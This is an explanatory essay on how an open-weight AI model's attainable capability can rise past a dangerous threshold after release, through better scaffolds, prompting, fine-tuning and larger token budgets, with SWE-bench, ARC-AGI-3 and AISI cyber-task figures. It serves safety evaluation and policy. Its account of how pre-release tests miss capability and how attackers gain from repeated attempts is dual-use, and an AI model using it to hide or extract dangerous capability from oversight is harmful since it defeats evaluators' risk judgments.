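# How a released AI model can cross a dangerous capability threshold after its evaluation

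## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Developers of large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and use the results to decide who may use a model and how. Each test measures the model together with the instructions, software and computing budget the testers gave it. After release, other people write better instructions and software, or use more computation, and the same model then completes tasks it failed in the tests. These gains could move a model past a level of ability that its developer or a government considers dangerous, months or years after the last test. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

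A harmless case from July 2026 shows how large such a gain can be. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules an AI system has to work out by playing. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at them, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the trouble to the software that connected the model to the games. That software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. Without changing the model, OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with a summary. On the public games, the score, which compares the model's moves with a human baseline, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

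OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize, the foundation behind the games, found a similar gap in the next model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to the provider's own features. At the "low" reasoning effort setting, the scores are 17.5% and 98.0%. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, because the standard software allows a fair comparison between models and the adapted software shows how well a model does with its provider's features. Someone who wants to know what harm a released model could do needs at least the second kind of score.

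### Models, scaffolds and thresholds

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections in an artificial neural network. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months, and they stay as they are when it stops. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model and modify it.

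The model takes in a prompt, which may include a question, instructions, worked examples or a picture, and returns an output. It reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often parts of words. Engineers usually also use tokens to measure run-time computation, the computation the model uses while working on a task. Tools are programs the model can call, such as a search engine or a command line. A scaffold, or harness, is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop so that it can act over many steps. In the ARC case, the scaffold deleted the reasoning.

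Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller dataset. Unlike a new prompt or scaffold, it changes the model's weights. In the *SIA* (2026) experiments, rewriting the scaffold changed how an agent searched for solutions, while further training added patterns that no scaffold had produced, such as finer distinctions between similar criminal charges in a legal classification test. A post-training enhancement is any technique that raises performance after the main training run. Elicitation is the use of such techniques to get the best performance a model is capable of.

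An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Users of a closed model send requests to the provider's servers and never hold the weights. People often call open-weight models open source, although the training data and training code usually stay private, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

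A capability evaluation tests what a model can do on some kind of task. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer, evaluator or law treats a model as able to contribute to severe harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the threshold as the point where a specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor. To reach it, the actor needs expertise, money, materials and access, and AI can supply part of what is missing. A threshold therefore depends on the person or group using the model as well as on the model itself. A state laboratory may need much less additional help than a novice, and a test score is only an indirect measure of how much an actor still lacks.

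### Effective and attainable capability

Effective capability is what a model can do in one particular set-up. It is a function of five things:

C(weights, scaffold, tools, budget, fine-tuning), or C(w, s, u, b, f) for short.

Here w stands for the weights as released, s for the scaffold with its prompts, u for the tools, b for the run-time budget and f for any later fine-tuning of w. C can be measured as the share of a fixed set of tasks that the system completes, or as a time horizon, which is the length of task that the system completes at a stated success rate. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

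The inputs interact, so a scaffold that helps one model can hurt another. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), an automated method wrote scaffolds for models that work on software security. A scaffold written for one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, raised the success rate of Gemma-4-31B by 24.5 percentage points and lowered that of GPT-OSS-120B by 12.2 points. A scaffold's effect also depends on the model's working memory. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), a tidier scaffold raised the number of coding tasks that an unchanged model solved completely from 43 to 72 out of 169 when the model could take in only about 20,000 tokens at a time. With a much wider window, the old and new scaffolds scored about the same on that benchmark. Saying that a scaffold "adds ten points" therefore means little without specifying the model, the working conditions and the tasks.

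Attainable capability is the best that anyone could get out of the model at a given date. Let M(t) be the set of all combinations of scaffold, tools, run-time budget and fine-tuning that people know how to assemble at date t for no more than a stated sum B. Then

A(t) = the maximum of C(w, s, u, b, f) over all (s, u, b, f) in M(t).

As long as methods stay known and affordable, A(t) cannot fall. If every combination available in January is still available in June, June's maximum is at least as high as January's, because people can still use January's best combination. A bad new scaffold doesn't lower the maximum, because nobody has to use it. The condition can fail if a provider retires a closed model or stops offering fine-tuning, a search service that the scaffold relied on shuts down, or computation becomes more expensive. The proof is also no reason to expect A(t) to rise, since M(t)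 can grow for years without gaining a member better than its current best.

In an invented example, a model attempts a fixed set of tasks scored from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 60 and a budget B of $100 per task.

| Months after release | What changes | Score | Cost per task | A(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A simple scaffold, run for a long time | 38 | $80 | 38 |
| 6 | Someone publishes a scaffold that checks its own work | 52 | $95 | 52 |
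| 9 | A team fine-tunes the model to use that scaffold | 63 | $400 | 52 |
| 15 | Another scaffold appears, cheap but weaker | 45 | $20 | 52 |
| 20 | The cost of running the fine-tuned version falls | 63 | $90 | 63 |

The model crosses the threshold in month 20, when a price falls, without any new discovery. For a user with $400 to spend, it had already crossed it in month 9.

Suppose that the evaluators at release ran the simple scaffold only briefly and measured 34. The elicitation gap, A(t) minus the measured value, was 4 points at release and 29 points in month 20. More careful testing at release could have found the 4 points. The other 25 came from later work and a lower price, so no test at release could have measured them directly. The model's headroom is the improvement still possible above A(t) without training a new model. The table does not show how large it is.

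The definition also doesn't specify whose knowledge and money count. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. A(t) is higher for the richest than for the poorest, but the difference shrinks whenever a team publishes its work, because a fine-tuned version that was expensive to make may be free to download. For open-weight models, they propose that evaluators judge the "upper envelope of what the weights make possible", meaning what a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning. This is close to A(t) with a large B.

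The highest of many noisy scores is often a fluke, so Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used the 98th percentile instead of the maximum. From the scores of thousands of post-trained models, they estimated how this boundary depends on the amount of computation used in the original training. When they fitted the boundary on earlier models and checked it on later ones, it was nearly stationary on four of six benchmarks and rose over time in mathematics. Because the boundary is based on many different models tested with one procedure, it reflects advances in fine-tuning better than advances in scaffolds. It is still a useful check on the assumption that attainable capability rises in every area.

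### Changes that look like gains in capability

Removing a model's safeguards changes which requests it refuses but leaves its underlying ability roughly the same, so C here means the model's performance when it does not refuse.

When a million people download a model, more people can misuse it, but the most that any one of them can do with $100 does not directly change. The spread of copies probably makes M(t) grow faster indirectly, because more people try out scaffolds and fine-tuning.

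Newer models cause the most confusion because they tend to arrive with better scaffolds. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, news reports put its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% at launch. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a correction to the site's own coverage, explained that the first score came from adapted software and the second from the standard software. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, so the new model accounts for the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%. The further rise to 99.9% comes from the scaffold, and only this kind of improvement counts as a gain for a model already released.

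### The argument and its early statements

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) contains most of the elements of this claim. It uses the term "post-deployment enhancements" for modifications made to a model after its first deployment, and warns that these could cause jumps in capability that nobody had allowed for. Its examples are fine-tuning, step-by-step prompting, external tools, automated searches for better prompts, and frameworks for building models into larger programs. It compares the model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools available. Users had already found that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers, an instance of what some called a "capabilities overhang".

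The same paper discussed how models spread. Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week users had posted them on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues recommended that developers repeat their risk assessments after release whenever significant new information about a model's capabilities emerged.

That December Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, widened the term to cover post-training enhancements, including those a developer applies before release. They sorted these into tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. They compared them by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to grow to match an enhancement. Their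 policy concern was that far more people could afford to improve a leading model than to train one. The computation for training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as a model's original training. They proposed a safety buffer, or safety margin, in which precautions begin some distance below the capability level that evaluators regard as dangerous.

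The argument has five premises.

1. What a model can do depends on the system around it as well as on its weights.
2. Methods for building that system, and for fine-tuning, improve after the model's release.
3. In at least one dangerous domain the gains can be large enough to lift a model from below a capability threshold to above it.
4. Nobody observes the crossing when it happens.
5. Nobody can withdraw weights that the public has downloaded.

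The conclusion is that an open-weight model whose attainable capability really was below a threshold at release can later rise above it, at a date nobody has recorded, and that no recall can then bring it back below. This is a claim about what can happen to some models, not about whether any model has crossed in this way or how likely a crossing is. It can hold even if the evaluators measured A(0) perfectly. A closed model can also cross the threshold unobserved, but its provider can still restrict or retire it.

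A model's performance depends by definition partly on the surrounding system, since no model runs without an input and a budget. How much the system matters is an empirical question, and the evidence is uneven. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared coding scaffolds, including Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, across several models. Averaged over the models, no pair of scaffolds differed, though for single models the differences ran from 14 points in one direction to 9 in the other. These scaffolds already worked well, whereas the original scaffold in the ARC case discarded information the model needed. Large gains are probably most common where the first set-up was poor, so the quality of the test at release matters a good deal.

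The claim that methods improve after release is wholly empirical. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) provides good evidence for it. Huang and Yang, two researchers working with other companies' models, wrote a scaffold in which a model drafts a proof, looks for errors in it and revises it. The scaffold accepts the proof only after it passes five checks. On the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, from 31.6% to about 85.7%. The lower score was a fair baseline, because it came from letting the model pick the best of 32 attempts at each problem. MathArena, an independent evaluator, then ran the same scaffold on a contest for university students and found a rise from 57.7% to 94.5%.

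But Zhang and colleagues saw almost no change on four benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues also noticed that enhancements often work only once a model is large enough, so new techniques may do little for smaller models that have already been released.

The premise about thresholds is the most open to challenge of the five. It too is empirical, and evidence from puzzles and olympiads applies to it only by analogy. How much a better score makes harm more feasible also varies by domain. According to CSIS, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol compared with those who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. Computer security has fewer physical obstacles, so a better score there is more likely to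 mean that an attacker can do more.

The crossing goes unobserved partly for a conceptual reason. A(t) is a maximum over methods that no one can list in full, so no finite set of tests can establish that it is still below the threshold. A single successful test would establish that it is above, but whether anyone keeps running such tests on old models is a practical matter that funding could change.

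The last premise holds because people can copy released weights. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional", since a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public.

The conclusion has two qualifications. First, crossing the threshold adds little danger if something equally capable is already cheap and easy to get, so Tse and colleagues recommend comparing a release with existing tools and closed models. Second, the threshold can move. In their framework, the tolerable level of capability depends on how well a society can withstand the harm, so patching software or screening DNA orders better could bring the same model back within tolerable limits without changing its weights. Defenders can also use open weights for this work, and the outcome then depends on whether they adapt faster than attackers gain from the same improvements.

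## How prompts, tools and scaffolds raise a fixed model's performance

A language model on its own continues a text one token at a time. It cannot delete what it has written, it has no calculator or files, and it gets no feedback on whether its answer worked. People can improve its performance without changing its weights by writing a better prompt or building a scaffold around it. Most of these techniques make up for a particular weakness, and they do little if the model lacks that weakness or the task isn't affected by it.

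### Worked examples and written reasoning

A model may fail simply because the prompt doesn't make clear what kind of answer the user wants. If the prompt contains a few solved problems of the same kind, the model tends to continue the pattern. Such examples greatly improved the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Davidson and colleagues point out that a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion weights and some worked examples beat a model with 175 billion weights and no examples. On two other tests, the examples helped only about as much as doubling the model's size.

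Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the working to the examples in a prompt. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After examples that gave only answers, the model answered 27. After examples with working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Eight such examples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. On single-step problems, they made little difference to accuracy or lowered it. Models well below 100 billion weights wrote fluent but illogical working and scored lower than they did with answer-only examples.

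A model that must answer a multi-step problem at once has nowhere to write down intermediate results. If it writes out its reasoning, it can use each result in the next step. Wei and colleagues tested two other explanations for why written reasoning helps. To test whether the gain comes from the extra computation that writing allows, they had the model write a row of dots instead. To test whether reasoning just helps the model recall relevant knowledge, they had it reason after giving its answer. In both tests the model did about as well as with no reasoning, which suggests that the content of the steps matters.

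Writing out the reasoning doesn't prevent all errors. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions from one model and found that 46% were nearly right, apart from slips such as a miscalculation or a missing step. The rest contained misreadings of the problem or incoherent reasoning. A calculator would have fixed only the miscalculations.

### Tools

A model recalls a date or multiplies two numbers by predicting the next token, just as it writes anything else, and it can get either wrong without any sign of an error. To use a tool, it writes a request in an agreed format. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues writing from there.

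Toolformer, one of the systems that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. It beat the largest GPT-3, which is about 26 times its size, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. Its translation did not noticeably improve, even though it could call a translator.

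Tools can also give a model abilities that no prompt could. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent built on GPT-4 that read equipment manuals, wrote code for laboratory robots and used the robots to synthesise several substances.

### A software bug with and without a scaffold

Software repair shows how prompts, tools and scaffolds work together, and it has the best public record of single models tested with many scaffolds. The SWE-bench benchmark contains 2,294 problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system receives a report and the project's code from before the repair, and has to change the code to fix the problem. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that the rest of the code still works.

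OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces an example from SymPy, a library for algebra. The function kernS, which turns text into a formula, crashes when given the text (2\*x)/(x-1). According to the error message, the function uses the variable kern before giving it a value. A fix must do more than stop the crash, because the hidden test checks that kernS returns the formula 2x/(x − 1).

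In the earliest SWE-bench set-up, a search program picks out files that share words with the bug report and pastes them into the prompt. The model then writes the whole repair in one reply. A capable model might well spot that kern has no value for this input, but it has to write the repair as a patch, which is a list of changes in a strict format with exact line numbers. Chen, Lin and colleagues observed in *CodeR* (2024) that models struggle with both the format and the line numbers. If one line number is off, the patch may fail even if the idea behind it is correct. The model also cannot look for a file that the search program missed, or find out that its repaired function returns the wrong formula.

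The scaffold presented in *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) runs the model in a loop instead. At each step the model writes a short thought and one command, and the scaffold runs the command and puts the output into the next prompt. In a typical run, the model would start on kernS by writing a short script that makes the failing call. It would run the script, read the file and line from the error, search the project for kernS, open the file at that point and replace a few lines. The scaffold checks each edit for syntax errors. If it finds any, it discards the edit and shows the model what was wrong. The model would then run its script again. If the crash were gone but the formula were wrong, the model could see this in the output and try another change. When the model submits its work, the scaffold produces the patch by comparing the edited files with the originals, so the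 model never has to write one.

Successful runs with GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, took a median of 12 steps and cost $1.21. Yang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the scaffold one at a time to see what each contributed. On SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks, the model solved 18.0% with the complete scaffold, 10.3% without the editing command, and 15.0% without the syntax check. The check matters because an attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only a 57.2% chance after one failure.

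Giving the model more information sometimes lowered its score. SWE-agent shows 100 lines of a file at a time and shortens all but the last five outputs to a single line each. The score fell to 12.7% when it showed the model whole files and to 15.0% when it kept the full history. Old text takes up space in the context window and also seems to distract the model.

A badly chosen tool can be worse than none. When Yang and colleagues gave the model a search command that showed one match at a time, as programmers' editors do, it scored 12.0%, compared with 15.7% with no search command. The model tended to page through every match until it ran out of budget or working memory. A three-point difference on this test is only nine tasks, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

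### Dividing the work and choosing among answers

A model can lose track of its plan on a long task, and it chooses badly when it has too many possible actions. CodeR, which Chen and colleagues built mostly at Huawei, divides the repair of a software bug among five copies of one model. One copy, the manager, picks a plan, and the other four reproduce the bug, locate it, edit the code and test the result. Each copy has its own instructions and a limited set of commands, and passes on a summary when it finishes. The scaffold stores the plan and makes the copies follow its order, so the model doesn't have to remember the plan.

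When Chen and colleagues removed the plan and the division of labour from the system, the number of tasks it solved fell from 11 to 5 out of 50. The sample is small, and part of the complete system's advantage may come from extra computation, because it sent about 30 requests per task while the reduced version sent 18.

Another weakness is that a model may solve a problem on only some attempts. A scaffold can collect several answers and keep the most common one, or the one a second model rates highest. For code, it can keep an answer that passes tests. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues review, a model with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and a fine-tuned copy of it picked the best. This beat a model with 175 billion weights that answered once. Other scaffolds choose among partial solutions, so they can drop a bad line of reasoning early. These methods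 work only if there is a way to tell good answers from bad ones, which is easier for a program with tests than for a business plan.

### How much training each technique replaces

Ten points on a maths test and ten points on a coding test are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues therefore used the compute-equivalent gain, which they calculated in four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with computation C, without the enhancement.
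2. Measure the performance p\* of a model trained with the same C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that training would need to reach p\* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Google trained versions of its PaLM model with 62 billion and 540 billion weights on the same amount of text, so training computation was proportional to size. Step-by-step examples in the prompt raised the smaller version's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by more than increasing its size to 540 billion weights would have. The improvement was therefore equivalent to multiplying training computation by at least 540/62, or about 9.

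Where no such pair of models exists, Davidson and colleagues sometimes assumed that multiplying training computation by a given factor always adds the same number of points. In one study, a verifier trained to check every step of a solution raised a maths score by 8 points over one trained only on final answers. A model with about 200 times as much training computation had scored 20 points higher. On that assumption, the verifier's 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training computation by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

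The survey covers techniques published up to 2023. These rows come from its main table, with some detail from the text:

| Technique | Kind | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Looking up similar text while writing | Tools | over 43 on one text-prediction test; almost none on two others | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
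| Worked examples | Prompting | over 26 on SuperGLUE; about 2 on some tests | none | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Prompting | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| LATS, an agent that tests and revises its code | Scaffolding | over 10 on short coding problems | none | about 80 |
| Best of 100 answers, chosen by a verifier | Choosing answers | over 26 on school maths | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | Data | about 5 in science; over 67 in maths | 10% | 1 |

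Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. With the LATS scaffold, GPT-3.5 beat its successor GPT-4, which had only some worked examples in its prompt.

The one-time costs don't include human labour. Davidson and colleagues estimate that labelling the 800,000 steps used to train the step-checking verifier took thousands of hours. A hundredfold increase in running costs is a serious obstacle for a company with millions of users, but not for someone who needs a single answer for a harmful purpose.

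The individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their numbers from papers by the techniques' inventors, who had reason to pick flattering benchmarks. Fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions, for example, gave a factor of over 3,900 on human ratings, which it aimed to improve, but no gain on many standard tests. A large factor can also mean that more training barely helps on that benchmark. For one combination of cleaned data and voting, the fixed-points assumption gives a factor of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues call some of these figures implausible. The PaLM comparison probably overstates the gain as well, because Google had trained the larger model on too little text for its size. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when they used data from newer models.

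Davidson and colleagues lacked the data to tell how gains from different techniques combine. Two tenfold gains would make a hundredfold gain if they multiplied, but they suspected diminishing returns. In one of their sources, adding six techniques one after another to AlphaCode, a coding model, raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the six steps lowered it slightly. They also expected some techniques to stop improving. There may be no much better way to vote among answers, whereas tools and agent designs seemed to have room to improve.

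### Released models on SWE-bench

SWE-bench avoids some of these problems because many teams ran the same models on the same tasks. GPT-4 Turbo has the clearest history, here on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite:

| Set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| A search program picks files and the model writes a patch in one reply | 2.7% |
| A loop with an ordinary command line | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent | 18.0% |
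| CodeR | 28.3% |

OpenAI gives the same range and concluded that a risk assessment has to consider what outsiders may later add to a model. CodeR appeared in June 2024, about seven months after the model, and cost about $3 per task, compared with 13 cents for the single reply. A careful evaluator could have measured something like 11% when OpenAI released the model, because the ordinary command line already existed. The rest of the rise came from scaffolds that other people wrote afterwards.

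In August 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified with Agentless, the best open-source scaffold, up from 16% on the original SWE-bench. This often-quoted doubling came mainly from the change of test, because SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from which software developers had removed unclear reports and unfair tests. To isolate the scaffold's effect, scores need to be compared on the same tasks. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), written for the research institute Epoch AI, gives 23% for GPT-4o with SWE-agent and 33.2% with Agentless.

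Brand and Denain also report that DeepSeek's R1-0528 solved 33% with Epoch's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. Agentless was older than the model, so scaffold improvements after the model's release don't explain the gap. Some models in Epoch's tests often failed to call the tools correctly, and developers train their models to suit some scaffolds better than others. An evaluator can therefore badly underestimate a new model by using a scaffold that is unfamiliar to it.

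Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, deliberately measured a similar gap. Their "low-elicitation" scaffold gave a model two kinds of command line and a file editor, and stopped it after 50 messages. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use the model. The best scaffolds typically have separate prompts for finding the fault, writing tests and trying again, and many use more run-time computation. They would probably help less on other work, because their designers knew the benchmark.

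On Cybench, a set of computer security tasks, Pimpale and colleagues forecast a much smaller gap, 55% against 66% at the start of 2026. They thought this was probably because far fewer people had worked on scaffolds for Cybench. If so, a small gap between known scaffolds in a dangerous field is weak evidence that a model has little left to gain from better ones.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) groups the public results for SWE-bench Verified by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks with nine different scaffolds, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median range was 15.6 points. Repeated entries with the same scaffold and model typically differed by 5.4 points, so chance and small revisions explain only part of these ranges. Liu and colleagues do not attribute the differences entirely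 to scaffolds, because teams also differed in effort. The model labels are also imprecise, since Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and the leaderboard entries do not always include the date that distinguishes them.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost its value for comparing leading models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws, such as tests that required a function name the task description never mentioned. Every leading model OpenAI checked could also reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions, so these must have been in its training data.

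Contamination of this kind inflates a model's score, but it does not easily explain why one model does better with a new scaffold, because the same weights produced both results. About 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed, so the highest score a system could reach by solving all the others is about 84%. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast 87% for the best systems in January 2026, and the best actual score around then was 80.9%.

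### Techniques that developers have trained into newer models

The largest gains in this section were seen in models from 2020 to 2024. Since then, developers have trained models to reason in steps and use tools, so newer models do both without special prompting. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that smaller models now also benefit from step-by-step reasoning, because developers fine-tune them for it or train them to imitate a larger model.

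Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much the old prompt to reason step by step still improves models' scores. They compared it with direct answers, which they got in two ways. First, they asked for only the final answer, but many models reasoned anyway. Second, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off a few words later, which left no room to reason. When asked for only the final answer, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode switched off, still gave long answers to 79% of the competition maths questions. The step-by-step prompt improved its score by 2.7 points over the requested answers and by 16.0 points over the forced ones. Written reasoning still helps this model a lot, but a user who adds the prompt today gains little because the model mostly reasons without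 it.

Adding solved examples to a prompt can now lower a model's accuracy. Ariel and colleagues put five solved problems, showing only the answers, before each school maths question, and accuracy fell by an average of 5.7 points across 29 open-weight models. The models copied the short answers and nearly stopped reasoning, with the share of long answers falling from 43.7% to 4.0%. When the models could not reason with or without the examples, adding the examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points. An evaluator using a prompt that helped GPT-3 in 2020 could therefore underestimate a model from 2026.

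Scaffolds have also become simpler. The default scaffold in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is a plain loop with a command line and two editing tools, in formats that leading developers already use. Even so, scores rose significantly in February 2026 when Epoch upgraded this scaffold, the test environments and the token limits together. Epoch does not separate the effects of the three changes.

Estimates from 2026 differ on how much the choice of scaffold still matters. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three recent open-weight models and attributed only 0.3% of the variation in success to the scaffold, which mainly affected cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites 34-point gaps between SWE-agent and a general-purpose scaffold for both GPT-5 and Claude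 Sonnet 4.5.

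## What longer and repeated runs add

Scaffolds also affect how much work a model finishes before a time limit ends the run. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compared two scaffolds, Codex and Terminus-2, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Under the standard time limits, OpenAI's models scored much higher with Codex. Most of the gap disappeared when the models had up to 32 times as long, which suggests that Codex mainly made them faster.

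A user can therefore often get more from a fixed model by letting it use more run-time computation, either in one long attempt or in repeated attempts. In a long attempt, the model has time to investigate, notice mistakes and correct them. In repeated attempts, it starts afresh each time, and the user keeps whichever attempt succeeds.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

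1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. An evaluator who gave it only one attempt would have a 95% chance of seeing it fail.

Real attempts are less independent than this because they all use the same weights. A model that misunderstands a task once will probably misunderstand it again. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) assumes independence only between runs of one task, because all those runs share the task's difficulty. The distinction matters whenever p is an average over many tasks. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at half the tasks and never succeeds at the other half. Its average is still 5%, but it solves only about 33% of the tasks within 10 attempts, and it can never solve more than 50%. Attempts against a real target can also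 affect each other, since a failed break-in may alert the defenders.

Someone also has to recognise the attempt that worked. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the small open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct found a correct answer to 82.9% of the problems in a maths benchmark when it had 100 attempts at each, and to 98.44% when it had 10,000. But when the answer was chosen by majority vote or by a second model's ratings, accuracy stopped improving at around 100 attempts. A majority vote will not select a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand attempts.

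Automatic tests are better at finding a rare correct answer, but they also accept some wrong ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that making more attempts doesn't help separate these from the correct answers. Suppose 5 of every 100 answers are correct, and a test accepts all 5 along with a tenth of the 95 wrong ones. Only about a third of the accepted answers are then correct, however many attempts the model makes. An attacker trying to break into a computer has a nearly perfect test, because success gives access. Someone with fifty versions of a laboratory protocol may have to try them to learn which one works.

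### One long attempt

A long attempt soon produces more text than the model can process at once. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces older text with a summary, as in the ARC case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses compaction in its long runs.

Whether one long attempt beats several short ones depends on how the chance of success grows with the budget. Let q(x) be the chance of success in one attempt with budget x. As *Failing to Explore* (2026) sets out, dividing x equally among n attempts is better if

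1 − (1 − q(x/n))^n > q(x).

If q rises steadily with diminishing returns, as in q(x) = cx^α with α below 1, splitting the budget across several runs helps while success is rare but stops helping above a certain budget.

For many agent tasks, though, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens a model needs to solve a given task varies little between attempts. The chance of success is therefore close to zero until the token budget nears that number, and then it climbs steeply. Ten attempts that all stop short of that number will mostly fail, so they can't replace one attempt that is ten times as long.

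*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares one long attempt with ten short ones at the same total token budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeds. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, the ten short attempts overtook the long one at about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, they did so only at 23 million tokens or more. At the largest budgets, dividing the tokens among ten attempts raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6% on the academic questions, but only from 67.3% to 70.1% on the software tasks.

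In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model for competitive programming scored about 0.49 when it spent 160,000 tokens checking and revising one solution, and about 0.45 when it spent them on separate solutions. It did best when it combined the two approaches, making several attempts and revising each one. Separate attempts also have a practical advantage because they can run at the same time.

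### AISI's tests with larger budgets

In March 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular published the results of hacking tests with budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI's tests used "narrow cyber tasks", self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting a weakness in a target system. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget, up to the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

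With a limit of 50 million tokens, these runs cost about $10 each on average, and always less than $60. An evaluation is expensive because it involves running many tasks several times each, whereas an attacker may care about only one target.

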